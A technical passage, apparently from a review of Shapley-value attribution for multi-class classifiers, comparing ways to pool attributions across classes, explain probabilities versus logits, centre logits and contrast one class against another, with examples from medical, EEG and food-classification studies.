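$$I_j=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_{jk}^{(i)}\bigr|=\frac{P_j}{K}.$$

They differ in what else they report.

| Study | Number of classes | Form of the pooled score | Attributions reported by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 5 | Plain average | A plot of the top 20 proteins for every class |
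| Patel and colleagues | 4 | Average within each class, then across classes | A stacked chart and the leading features for every class |
| Plabon and colleagues | 5 | Average rescaled to percentages | None |
| Gören and colleagues | 4 | Average rescaled to add up to one | A signed plot for one class |

In Patel and colleagues' results, the leading genes differ considerably between classes. They are MLH1, EPM2AIP1 and MSH4 for tumours with unstable repetitive DNA, and CYP8B1 and PPP4R4 for tumours with mutations in the gene POLE. For tumours with few changes in the number of copies of DNA segments, the main genes are MED14OS and PPP4R4. CDKN2A is the dominant gene for tumours with many such changes, the subtype with the worst survival, but it isn't among the nine genes and microRNAs that Patel and colleagues name when they describe their chart for all classes together.

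Xu and colleagues rank proteins by the pooled score but draw conclusions about particular diseases. For example, they report that the protein SETMAR in spinal fluid can help distinguish frontotemporal dementia from Parkinson's disease, and that ARRDC3 separates Parkinson's from the other conditions. A pooled score can't support either statement, because it would be the same for a protein that distinguished other diseases.

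Class-wise results for rare classes also need caution. Xu and colleagues built and tested their model on spinal fluid from 2,230 people, of whom only 46 had frontotemporal dementia and 37 had dementia with Lewy bodies. On the test data, the model's F1 scores for these diseases were 0.40 and 0.15, respectively. (F1 combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right, and a perfect score is 1.) The attributions for dementia with Lewy bodies therefore describe a model that mostly fails to recognise the disease.

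Plabon and colleagues give F1 scores for each class but only pooled attributions. They compared models with and without two heart-signal channels (ECG). In the model with ECG, the two channels received 30.90% of the total attribution. The F1 scores suggest that some classes benefit much more than others:

| Location of discharges | F1 without ECG | F1 with ECG | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 0.792 | 0.903 | 0.111 |
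| Generalised | 0.865 | 0.939 | 0.074 |
| Temporal | 0.875 | 0.935 | 0.060 |
| Centro-parietal | 0.919 | 0.973 | 0.054 |
| Occipital | 0.911 | 0.916 | 0.005 |

The pooled 30.90% doesn't show whether the model relies on ECG most for frontal discharges and least for occipital ones. This matters because the ECG channels may partly identify patients, as Plabon and colleagues warn, and recordings from the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data. If the model relied heavily on ECG for one or two classes, that would be a reason to check whether those classes came from only a few people. Plabon and colleagues also suggest that a frontal electrode may rank highly because it helps to separate frontal discharges from the others. They could have checked this, because they computed attributions for each class before averaging them.

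Gören and colleagues classify foods with the NOVA system, which runs from unprocessed (NOVA 1) to ultra-processed (NOVA 4). Pooled across classes, sodium has the highest importance, at 0.113, followed by water at 0.076 and total sugars at 0.055. Rankings from different parts of the data correlate at 0.912 or higher, but a pooled ranking this stable may still not hold for every class. The plot of signed Shapley values covers NOVA 4, which makes up 75.40% of the foods and has an F1 of 0.958. The hardest class is NOVA 2, culinary ingredients such as oils and sugar, with an F1 of 0.639, and the paper doesn't show which nutrients the model uses to recognise it.

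NOVA 2 makes up only 2.01% of the foods. With a perfect classifier, its probability would shift by an average of 0.039 over all foods, compared with 0.371 for NOVA 4 and 0.809 for the four classes together, so NOVA 2 would account for about 5% of the total. Gören and colleagues reduced this imbalance by explaining up to 25 foods per class in each of five test sets. A test set contains about ten NOVA 2 foods on average, so they made up roughly 12% of the foods explained. With this sampling, a perfect classifier's average shift for NOVA 2 would rise to about 0.13 if the baseline stayed at the class frequency. The model's training also gave extra weight to rare classes, which tends to raise their predicted probabilities. Both choices give NOVA 2 more influence on the pooled score, but its contribution still can't be separated from that of the other classes.

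### Stacked bar charts

A stacked bar chart shows pooled and per-class importance together, giving each feature one bar divided into coloured segments for its mean absolute attributions to the different classes. *Correlation vs Causation in Alzheimer's Disease* (Dabool and Mustafa, 2025) uses one for a model that assigns people to five diagnostic groups, from normal cognition to Alzheimer's disease. A clinical rating of dementia severity has the longest bar, with especially large segments for two of the groups. The legend identifies the groups only by numbers from 0 to 4, so a reader needs the coding to tell which diagnoses they are.

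The chart shows the classes but still sorts the features by the total length of their bars, which is the pooled score. In the three-class example, the bar for $x_2$ comes first even though $x_1$ has the longer segments for A and B. SHAP's summary plot normally keeps only the 20 features with the largest totals, so the best predictor of a rare class can be missing. Ranking the features separately for each class avoids this and takes almost no extra computation, since the attributions already exist. In the explanation library Alibi, Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers* ranks the features for each class and then by the sum over classes.

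Segments in stacked bars are also hard to compare between features, because only those next to the axis start from the same line. The bars don't show signs, so a reader can't tell whether a feature raises the scores of two classes together or raises one and lowers the other.

When the model's outputs are explained as probabilities, a feature's attributions sum to zero across the classes. Its attribution for one class therefore can't be larger in magnitude than those for all the other classes combined, so no class can fill more than half of the feature's bar. In the example, $x_2$ separates C from A and B, and C fills exactly half of its bar while A and B share the rest. A reader who doesn't know about the zero sum could conclude that $x_2$ broadly influences all three classes.

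### The case for absolute pooling

The zero sum also provides the best argument for absolute pooling. Whatever probability a feature adds to some classes, it takes from others, so the positive attributions are exactly as large in total as the negative ones. Half the absolute sum,

$$M_j=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}|\phi_{jk}|,$$

is therefore the amount of probability that the feature moves between classes. In the example, $x_1$ moves 10 percentage points between A and B, and $x_2$ moves 12 between C and the other two. Ranking $x_2$ first is the right answer to the question of which feature moves more probability.

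Half the sum of a feature's absolute attributions across classes is a sensible score for deciding which features to keep or measure. A hospital has to decide whether to order a blood test before it knows the diagnosis, so a single score per feature fits that decision. Unlike the signed sum, this score is zero only if every attribution behind it is zero. For probabilities, it is also easy to interpret as the amount moved from one class to another. That interpretation fails for logits, because a feature can raise all of them at once.

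Even for choosing features, the right ranking depends on what the model is for. Suppose the probabilities in the example are correct and only one feature can be measured. With $x_2$ alone, the best guess is C when $x_2=+1$, which is right 45.3% of the time, and A or B when $x_2=-1$, which is right 39.3% of the time, for an average of 42.3%. With $x_1$ alone, the best guess is A when $x_1=+1$ and B when $x_1=-1$, which is right 43.3% of the time. So $x_1$ gives more correct guesses even though it shifts less probability. But $x_2$ gives more accurate probabilities. It reduces the squared error, summed over the classes, by 0.0216, compared with 0.0200 for $x_1$.

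### Taking the maximum over classes

Another option is to score a feature by its largest absolute attribution across the classes. With three classes and a single instance, this gives the same result as the amount of probability moved. The three attributions sum to zero, so the largest in absolute value balances the other two and is always half the sum of the absolute values.

With four classes, the two scores can rank features differently. A feature with attributions of 0.10, 0.10, −0.10 and −0.10 shifts 20 percentage points of probability between classes, and its maximum is 0.10. A feature with attributions of 0.12, −0.04, −0.04 and −0.04 shifts only 12 points, but its maximum is 0.12. The maximum therefore ranks a feature that mainly affects one class above one with moderate effects on every class. Features that matter only for a rare class are still at a disadvantage, because their mean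 absolute attribution for that class remains small.

Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues (2024), in *shap-select*, use a maximum over classes that doesn't depend on the size of the attributions. Their reasoning is that a feature is important if it is important for predicting at least one class. The method works like this:

1. Train the model and compute Shapley values on separate validation data.
2. For each class, fit a logistic regression that predicts whether an instance belongs to the class from the Shapley values of all the features.
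3. For each feature, find the t-value in each regression, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Keep the largest one, without taking absolute values.
4. Remove the feature with the lowest score and repeat, so that two nearly identical features don't both look useless because each makes the other redundant.
5. Discard features whose best t-value is negative, and test whether the others are statistically significant.

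The sign of a coefficient matters because a negative one means that the feature tends to push the model's output away from the truth. The significance test includes a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of classes, because testing a feature on more classes makes it more likely to look useful by chance.

This rule doesn't penalise a rare class because its probability seldom changes much. But a rare class has few positive cases, so its standard errors are larger, and the correction makes the threshold even harder to meet as the number of classes grows. The rule also keeps a feature that improves predictions for one class but worsens them for another, and the final list doesn't show the harm.

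Kraev and colleagues tested the method only on a problem with two classes, fraudulent and legitimate card payments. The method kept six of 30 features and reached an F1 of 0.870, compared with 0.859 for a model with all 30. Boruta, another feature selection method, kept 11 features, reached 0.881 and took more than four times as long. These results support the regression approach but provide no evidence about taking the maximum over classes.

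### The naive Bayes dispute

Two of the researchers who proposed absolute pooling for naive Bayes classifiers now reject it. Vincent Lemaire, Fabrice Clérot and Marc Boullé, in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, summed the absolute one-vs-rest values across classes to find the features with the greatest impact on all classes. They mentioned that other ways of combining classes existed. Their experiments covered only two-class problems, where the sum just doubles the absolute value because the attributions for the two classes differ only in sign. In *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, Lemaire and Clérot (2026) write that the sum of absolute values "should not be used" because it loses the directional information carried by each class.

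Their argument concerns distances between instances. A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class, so on a logarithmic scale each feature makes a separate contribution. For feature $j$ and class $k$, the contribution to the one-vs-rest log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of the class divided by that of all the others) is

$$\ell_{jk}(x)=w_j\log\frac{P(x_j\mid k)}{P(x_j\mid \text{not }k)},$$

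where $w_j$ is the weight that the classifier gives to the feature. The Shapley value $\phi_{jk}(x)$ is this contribution minus its average over the data. The average is the same for every instance, so it cancels when one instance is compared with another:

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\bigl|\phi_{jk}(x)-\phi_{jk}(x')\bigr|=\sum_{j}\sum_{k}\bigl|\ell_{jk}(x)-\ell_{jk}(x')\bigr|.$$

The distance between two instances is therefore the same whether it is computed from Shapley values or log-odds contributions. Lemaire and Clérot also prove that this distance is at least as large as the total difference between the instances' log-probabilities for the classes, so two instances that are close together must get similar predictions.

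Both results require separate values for each class. In the three-class example, pooling across classes first gives all four instances the same values, 0.20 for $x_1$ and 0.24 for $x_2$, so every distance between them is zero, although the model assigns them to three different classes. With separate values, the instance assigned to A and the one assigned to B are 0.40 apart.

For three or more classes, the proof also assumes that the features are independent within the group of all the other classes, as Lemaire and Clérot state in a footnote. This assumption generally fails even if the features are independent within each class. For example, colour and shape are related among oranges and pears together because oranges tend to be both orange and round. The one-vs-rest values then only approximate the original classifier. This weakens the guarantee about predictions but not the objection to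 pooling.

The objection is decisive for comparing instances, but it doesn't settle how to rank features by their overall impact, which was the question in the 2023 paper. As the case for absolute pooling shows, a ranking can be useful without showing the direction of each feature's effect. However, the contributions are in log-odds, so their sum isn't a total change in probability.

Lemaire and Clérot tested their distance on 12 public data sets, six of which have only two classes. They gave each test instance the class of its nearest neighbour in the training data. They compared their distance with two versions of an older one based on $\log P(x_j\mid k)$, with and without a term for how common the whole combination of features is. They report accuracy and AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates the classes, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

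| Distance | Average accuracy | Average AUC | Average rank by AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wise Shapley values | 0.8312 | 0.8610 | 1.4 |
| Older distance | 0.8264 | 0.8580 | 2.0 |
| Older distance with additional term | 0.8225 | 0.8541 | 2.6 |

The differences are small, and no pair differed significantly at the 1% level. Most of the gain in accuracy over the older distance comes from one two-class data set on thyroid disease, where accuracy was 0.4145 instead of 0.3636. On the six data sets with three or more classes, the averages are 0.893 and 0.892. The older distance was slightly better on the data set with the most classes, a letter-recognition task with 26, at 0.9431 compared with 0.9398.

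More importantly, none of the three distances uses the pooled sum. The older distance also compares the instances class by class, so the experiment doesn't test whether keeping the classes separate helps. To test that, Lemaire and Clérot would have needed a fourth distance, based on each feature's pooled value, and data sets with at least three classes.

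## Explaining probabilities or logits

Attributions computed separately for each class can explain either the probability of the class or its logit. Researchers use both. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), for example, applies Shapley values to images with the logit of one target class as the payoff. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), work on attribution methods generally doesn't distinguish clearly between the two. But the two outputs can give very different explanations, partly because a model's predictions don't determine its logits.

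### Why a single logit is ambiguous

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the number can even depend on the input. For any function $g(x)$,

$$\frac{e^{z_k+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_k .$$

Suppose a model has three classes, A, B and C, and one feature, $x$, which is +1 or −1 equally often. Its logits are $z=(2x,\,0,\,-2x)$. When $x=+1$, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and when $x=-1$, those of A and C swap. Each logit averages zero, so with only one feature, the attribution for each class is the logit itself. Adding $2x$ to every logit gives $(4x,\,2x,\,0)$. The probabilities stay the same, but the mean absolute attributions don't:

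| Logits | A | B | C | Pooled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2x,\,0,\,-2x)$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $(4x,\,2x,\,0)$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

In the second version, C appears not to depend on $x$, although its probability is 0.016 for one value of $x$ and 0.867 for the other, while B appears to depend on $x$, although its probability is always 0.117. Only the differences between the classes' attributions are the same in both versions. A's attribution exceeds B's by $2x$ and C's by $4x$. The shift preserves these differences in any model because, by additivity, it adds the Shapley value of feature $j$ for $g$ to the feature's attribution for every class, and this term cancels when one class's attribution is subtracted from another's.

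The second version is realistic, because statisticians often fix one class's logit at zero when they fit softmax regression. Fixing C's logit gives $(4x,\,2x,\,0)$. Fixing A's instead gives $(0,\,-2x,\,-4x)$, so A now appears to be the class that doesn't depend on $x$.

A shift can also make a useless feature look important. Suppose $w$ is a second, independent feature that is +1 or −1 equally often. Adding $5w$ to every logit never changes a probability, but it gives $w$ a mean absolute attribution of 5 for all three classes, so even a class-wise summary ranks $w$ above $x$ for every class. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) describes the same problem for gradients, which measure how fast an output changes with each input. Two training runs could produce models that make the same predictions around an input, yet explaining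 their logits could rank its features in opposite orders.

### Does this happen in trained models?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". But they also ask why explanations of logits so often look sensible. Their hypothesis is that logits contain information about the input as well as the class. If $e^{z_k}$ is proportional to the probability of finding the input $x$ together with class $k$, then

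$$z_k=\log p(k\mid x)+\log p(x)+\text{constant}.$$

The term $\log p(x)$ measures how common such an input is. It is the same for every class, so it plays the role of $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on a network that sorts small images into 100 categories. Training the network to match the distribution of the images more closely made the gradients of its logits more informative, and worsening the match made them less informative. An attribution for a logit may therefore partly reflect what makes an image typical rather than what distinguishes its class from the others.

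Some training methods happen to remove the ambiguity. In softmax regression, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k-1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for the others. These gradients add up to zero, so gradient descent never changes the sum of a feature's weights over the classes, and this sum stays at zero if the weights start at zero.

Boosting, which builds a model from many small corrections, doesn't guarantee this, because the corrections for the different classes needn't cancel. *EBM Internals*, part of the documentation for the Python package InterpretML, shows a boosted three-class model trained on four rows of data. When the model's numerical feature is 7, that feature adds 13.3, 14.0 and 5.7 to the three logits. The feature's contributions to each logit average zero over the training data, so these numbers are also its Shapley values with those data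 as the background. They seem to show that a value of 7 makes every class more likely, which is impossible because the class probabilities sum to one.

### Subtracting the mean logit

The remedy is to subtract the mean of the $K$ logits from each of them:

$$\tilde z_k=z_k-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}z_j .$$

Adding $g$ to every logit also raises their mean by $g$, so these centred logits don't change. Because Shapley values are additive, we can get a feature's attributions for the centred logits without computing Shapley values again, by subtracting the mean of its $K$ logit attributions from each of them. The resulting attributions add up to zero over the classes, as attributions for probabilities do.

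In the example, the mean of $(4x,\,2x,\,0)$ is $2x$, and subtracting it restores $(2x,\,0,\,-2x)$. The useless feature $w$ gets zero for every class. In the InterpretML model, the mean of the three contributions is 11.0, and the centred values are +2.4, +3.0 and −5.3. A value of 7 therefore favours the first two classes over the third.

The predictions fully determine the centred logits, since

$$\tilde z_k=\log p_k-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j .$$

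This also makes them available for models that have no logits, such as random forests, as long as no probability is exactly zero.

However, a class's centred logit can rise while its probability falls. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and changing a feature moves their centred logits by +1, +2 and −3. The probability of A drops to 0.044, because B was already likely and its logit rises more than A's. Centring compares A's logit with the unweighted average across classes, in which the unlikely class C counts as much as B.

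### Multi-class additive models

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, found a way to correct such mismatches in generalised additive models. In these models, each logit is a sum of functions of single features,

$$z_k=\sum_j f_{jk}(x_j),$$

so a reader can plot every $f_{jk}$ as a curve. Apart from a constant, the curve is also the feature's marginal Shapley value for that logit, so what makes the curves misleading makes the attributions misleading too.

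Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with six models that each have three classes and a single feature. The logit curves for the three classes all rise in one model, all fall in another, and oscillate in a third. Yet all six models make identical predictions, in which class A becomes steadily more likely as the feature increases and the other two become less likely.

Additive models with two classes don't have this problem, because a single curve rises wherever the probability of the positive class does. To make curves for more classes equally easy to read, Zhang and colleagues propose two axioms:

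- Monotonicity: a class's curve may rise only where the logarithm of its probability rises on average, and fall only where it falls. The average covers the instances with that value of the feature.
- Smoothness: among all sets of curves that give the same predictions, the chosen set has the smallest total squared change, so that it contains no unnecessary jumps.

Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API) steps through a feature's values. At each step, it subtracts the mean change of the $K$ curves from each curve's change, which minimizes the squared changes. If that would move some class's curve in the wrong direction, API instead uses the nearest shift that doesn't. Such a shift always exists because ranking the classes by change in logit gives the same order as ranking them by proportional change in probability. Adding up the adjusted changes gives the new curves.

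API therefore differs from centring only where centring would show the wrong direction. If the feature in the last example is the model's only one, API turns the changes of +1, +2 and −3 into 0, +1 and −4. This stops the curve for A from rising, but the changes no longer add up to zero.

Zhang and colleagues applied API to a model of all births in the United States in 2011, with 12 classes: survival, the ten leading causes of death, and all other causes. The usual plots fix the logit for survival at zero. The curves for all 11 death classes then fall as birth weight rises to 3 kg, which suggests that low weight increases every risk. A medical expert who saw these plots questioned "why risk did not appear to differ more by cause of death".

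After API, the causes look very different. Complications of premature birth are more likely at low weights, but fatal accidents are less likely for the smallest babies. The risk of death from congenital malformations peaks at about 1.5 kg. The usual curves show each risk relative to survival, and that ratio can rise even when the risk itself falls, if the probability of survival falls faster.

Medical experts confirmed the new patterns, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether readers in general understand the new plots better. The monotonicity axiom guarantees the right direction only on average, not for each infant. API needs a curve for every feature, so centring is the simpler remedy for models that aren't additive.

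### What each class output measures

Two other class outputs are also immune to the shift. One is the log-probability, $\log p_k$. The other is the one-vs-rest log-odds, $\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$. In the one-feature example, the outputs give these attributions for A, B and C when $x=+1$:

| Class output | Attributions for A, B, C | What an attribution measures | Sum over classes |
|---|---|---|---|
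| Probability | +0.425, 0, −0.425 | Change in percentage points | Always zero |
| Raw logit | +2, 0, −2 or +4, +2, 0 | Change in a score with no fixed zero | Not fixed |
| Centred logit | +2, 0, −2 | Change relative to the average of all classes, on a log scale | Always zero |
| Log-probability | +2, 0, −2 | Proportional change in the probability | Varies |
| One-vs-rest log-odds | +3, 0, −3 | Proportional change in the odds against all other classes | Varies |

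On every scale, exact Shapley values sum over the features to the difference between the output and its baseline. But an explanation on one scale doesn't convert into one on another. Even the baselines differ, since the average probability of A is 0.441, while its average log-odds are −1.127, which corresponds to a probability of 0.245.

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) gives a common argument for explaining logits, which is that features' effects on a probability generally don't add up, whereas models such as logistic regression treat their effects on the logit as additive. In an additive model, a feature's attribution for the logit doesn't depend on the other features' values, which makes it easier to interpret. But the argument concerns models with two classes, where the log-odds are the difference between the two logits and any shift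 common to both cancels. With three or more classes, it supports centred logits rather than log-probabilities or one-vs-rest log-odds, which both contain the logarithm of a sum over classes and so generally aren't additive even when the logits are.

The case for explaining log-probabilities is that the usual training loss for an instance is minus the log-probability of its true class, so attributions for that output show how each feature reduces the loss. Lerma and Lucas note that the logit of the true class isn't enough, because the loss depends on all the logits. They tried log-probabilities in image heatmaps, which colour the regions that matter most, and saw few differences from heatmaps that used ordinary probabilities.

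### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

The scales differ most when a model is nearly certain. This table shows how much each output changes for the same change in probability:

| Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 (+0.4) | +0.588 | +2.197 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 (+0.09) | +0.095 | +2.398 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 (+0.009) | +0.009 | +2.312 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 (−0.009) | −2.303 | −2.312 |

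Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so extra evidence has little effect once the model is confident. Log-probabilities flatten out only near 1, and log-odds don't flatten out at either end. Centred logits are also unbounded, and a tiny probability for one class affects the centred logits of all the others. With three classes, if the probability of C falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 and B gains the difference, the centred logits of A and B both rise by about 1.5, although their probabilities hardly change.

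For gradients, flattening can erase the explanation. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that a gradient-based heatmap for the probability of class $c$ is a weighted sum of differences between logit heatmaps:

$$E_c^{\text{prob}}=p_c\sum_{k\ne c}p_k\,(E_c-E_k).$$

The differences remove any shift, as well as regions that support another class. For a photo with a cat and a boxer dog, the logit heatmap for the cat wrongly included the dog, but the probability heatmap didn't. However, when $p_c$ is almost 1, all the other $p_k$ are almost 0 and the heatmap fades. This happened with an image that a network classified as an axolotl with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$.

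Cai's solution is to explain $z_c+\log p_c$, which highlighted the right animal in both images. However, this sum contains a raw logit, so shifting the logits still changes the explanation. Replacing the raw logit with the centred logit would fix that.

Shapley values don't fade in this way, because efficiency fixes their total, however flat the curve is at the end. But they can hide how features interact. If either of two words is enough to make a model confident, the second adds almost nothing to the probability once the first is present, even if it adds a lot to the log-odds.

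Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, compared Shapley values for probabilities and one-vs-rest log-odds in language models that choose from a fixed list of answers. The main test used six models and 100 texts from two three-class tasks, medical triage and judging whether one sentence implies another. Delaunay removed the words with the highest attributions and measured how far the output fell. Attributions for each scale did slightly better when the fall was measured on that scale, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

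In one triage note about a stroke, the top five words were the same for probabilities and log-odds, but their order differed. The first two were "slurred" and "ambulance" for probabilities, and "droop" and "slurred" for log-odds.

The differences were clearer when Delaunay gave the models artificial rules, such as treating a case as urgent if the note contained either of two code words. Explanations on both scales included the code words almost every time, but telling an "or" rule from an "and" rule requires measuring the interaction between the words. Using log-odds identified 97.5% of the two-word "or" rules, and using probabilities identified 87.7%. For "and" rules, the figures were 91.1% and 100%. An "and" rule keeps the probability near 0 until both words are present, and the logarithm magnifies tiny differences near 0. Delaunay also had to replace probabilities below 0.0001 with that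 value, since the log-odds of zero are infinite.

Results for other attribution methods conflict. Lerma and Lucas expected logits to suit Grad-CAM, a heatmap method whose gradients can vanish, and probabilities to suit methods that add up gradients along a path of inputs. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found the reverse for these two families of methods, but neither result settles whether Shapley values should explain probabilities or logits.

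### When the rankings disagree

Explaining probabilities instead of logits can change which feature ranks first, even though a higher logit always means a higher probability in a two-class model. Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied this in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, using logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. They explained three outputs of the same model: the log-odds, the probability, and the decision, which is 1 if the log-odds are at least zero and 0 otherwise.

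As in other linear models, a feature's attribution for the log-odds is its weight times its distance from the average. For the other two outputs, the attribution also depends on how much each feature varies. Kumar and Chandran give the example of a bank that approves a loan if the log-odds are positive. Both features have a weight of 1, an average of 0 and a value of 0.1 for this applicant, so their attributions for the log-odds are equal. But the first feature varies widely, while the second rarely moves the log-odds by more than 0.1. Knowing the first makes approval almost certain, whereas knowing only the second leaves the decision uncertain, so the first has the larger attribution for the decision.

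The sign of an attribution can change too. When both features are at their averages, each gets an attribution of zero for the log-odds. But if the average log-odds are positive, each gets a positive attribution for the probability, because learning its value rules out extreme cases that would have lowered the expected probability.

Kumar and Chandran simulated a million instances to see how often the outputs disagree. With average log-odds of 1, and features that contribute standard deviations of 2 and 1 to the log-odds, they found:

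| Outputs compared | Instances with a sign disagreement | Instances with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 10.71% | 5.53% |
| Probability and decision | 16.81% | 5.24% |
| Log-odds and decision | 23.94% | 10.77% |

Log-odds and probabilities almost always agreed when the features varied very little, because the curve linking the two is nearly straight over a short range. When the features varied enormously, nearly all probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and agreed with the decisions.

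The global rankings were more stable. The first feature's mean absolute attribution was 2 times the second's for the log-odds, 2.18 times for the probability and 2.24 times for the decision. The order didn't change in any of the simulations, but they all used normally distributed features.

When a feature is skewed, even the global ranking of features can reverse between log-odds and probabilities. Suppose the log-odds are $u+w$, where $w$ is +1 or −1 equally often and $u$ is 20 for 5% of instances and 0 for the rest. For the log-odds, the mean absolute attribution is 1.9 for $u$ and 1 for $w$, so $u$ ranks first. For the probability, it is 0.05 for $u$ and 0.22 for $w$. The rare value of 20 brings the probability close to 1, but a value of 5 would have had almost the same effect.

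## Explaining one class against another

A classifier assigns an instance to class A because A's output is higher than those of the other classes, but the attributions for A alone don't show this comparison. In the three-class example, the model assigns the instance with $x_1=+1$ and $x_2=-1$ to A. The value of $x_2$ adds 6 percentage points to the probability of A, but it also adds 6 to that of B, so it doesn't explain why the model chose A over B. Several groups of researchers have proposed new kinds of attribution to deal with this, but the simplest remedy is to subtract B's attributions from A's.

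### Contrasts

To explain why a model favours A over B, take the difference between the two outputs, $f_A-f_B$, as the payoff of the game. By additivity, the attribution of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j(f_A-f_B)=\phi_{jA}-\phi_{jB}.$$

This is the feature's contrast between A and B, and it takes no new computation if the attribution table already exists. For the instance above, the contrasts are:

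| Comparison | Contrast of $x_1$ | Contrast of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| A against C | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| B against C | −0.10 | +0.18 | +0.08 |

A's lead over B comes entirely from $x_1$, but most of its lead over C comes from $x_2$. The attributions for A alone, 0.10 for $x_1$ and 0.06 for $x_2$, rank $x_1$ first and don't show that $x_2$ matters more against C.

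The totals in the table equal the differences in probability only because all three classes have the same baseline. In general, contrasts add up to the difference between the two classes' outputs minus the difference between their baselines. Suppose A has a baseline of 0.90 and B one of 0.05, and the predicted probabilities for one instance are 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. The contrasts add up to $0.10-0.85=-0.75$, so the features of this instance strongly favour B. A has the higher probability only because it is much more common.

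*Shapley in Context* in effect contrasts two classes in an example with FinBERT, a language model for financial text that gives the probabilities that a sentence is positive, neutral or negative. The paper explains a sentiment score equal to the probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". The score is 0.94 for a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter and −0.04 for a reference sentence that only mentions a financial statement for the year. The attributions are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to the difference of 0.98 between the two scores.

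A contrast also doesn't show which classes a word moved probability between. A contrast of +0.10 between positive and negative could mean that a word moved 10 percentage points from neutral to positive, 10 from negative to neutral, or 5 from negative to positive. In the example, the paper describes the reference sentence as neutral, so most of the 0.95 for "strong" probably came from the neutral class, which doesn't appear in the score.

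### How many comparisons?

A classifier with $K$ classes has $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 3 for three classes, 45 for ten and 499,500 for a thousand. The $K-1$ contrasts between the predicted class and each of the others determine all the rest, since the contrast between A and C is the sum of those between A and B and between B and C. For probabilities, these $K-1$ contrasts also determine the original attributions. A feature's attribution for A is the sum of its contrasts between A and every other class, divided by $K$. For $x_1$ above, that is $(0.20+0.10)/3=0.10$.

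The complete attribution table already contains the comparisons between classes, so the objection to explaining one class at a time applies only when someone reads a single class's attributions. Even these compare the class with all the others combined. The probability of A minus the total probability of the other classes is $2p_A-1$, so a feature's attribution for this difference is twice its attribution for A. This explains why the model predicts A, but not why it predicts A rather than B.

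*CLIMAX* (Nanavati and Prasad, 2023) has the same limitation. Nanavati and Prasad object that existing methods justify the predicted class without ensuring that its scores differ much from another class's. Their method builds on LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs for random variations of the instance. One version fits the linear model to the one-vs-rest log-odds instead of the probability. With three or more classes, this compares the predicted class with all the others combined, so it doesn't show which of them a feature rules out.

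Nanavati and Prasad argue more convincingly that an explanation of class B's score has little evidence behind it if none of the random variations belongs to B. CLIMAX therefore widens the neighbourhood until every class appears and then oversamples the rare ones. Someone computing Shapley contrasts might similarly check that the background data include both classes.

Grouping classes also reduces the number of comparisons. In the example, the contrast between "A or B" and C is zero for $x_1$ and $-0.24\,x_2$ for $x_2$. For a classifier of a hundred animal species, one could first contrast mammals with birds and then compare species within the winning group.

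Contrasts also depend on whether the outputs are probabilities or logits. Suppose a feature changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The difference between A and B shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, although A is still three times as likely as B. The feature therefore contributes negatively to a contrast between the probabilities of A and B. It contributes nothing to a contrast between their logits, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio $p_A/p_B$, which hasn't changed. Ratios seem the better choice for a question that concerns only A and B, while differences in probability also reflect the total probability of the two classes.

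### Shapley compositions

Noé and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, build a whole method on ratios. They object that explaining each class one-vs-rest ignores the fact that the probabilities are parts of a whole. Geologists face a similar problem with the mineral content of rocks, where a higher percentage of one mineral means a lower percentage of the others. Statisticians deal with such data using Aitchison geometry, which redefines arithmetic for lists of positive parts that add up to one:

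- Addition: multiply the matching parts, then divide by the total so that they add up to one again. Adding (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives products of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08, and hence (0.333, 0.400, 0.267). Bayes' rule combines a prior with new evidence in the same way.
- Subtraction: divide the matching parts instead of multiplying them, then rescale. Subtracting a list from itself gives equal parts, which play the role of zero.
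- Multiplication by a number: raise each part to that power, then rescale.
- Averaging: take the geometric mean of each part, then rescale.

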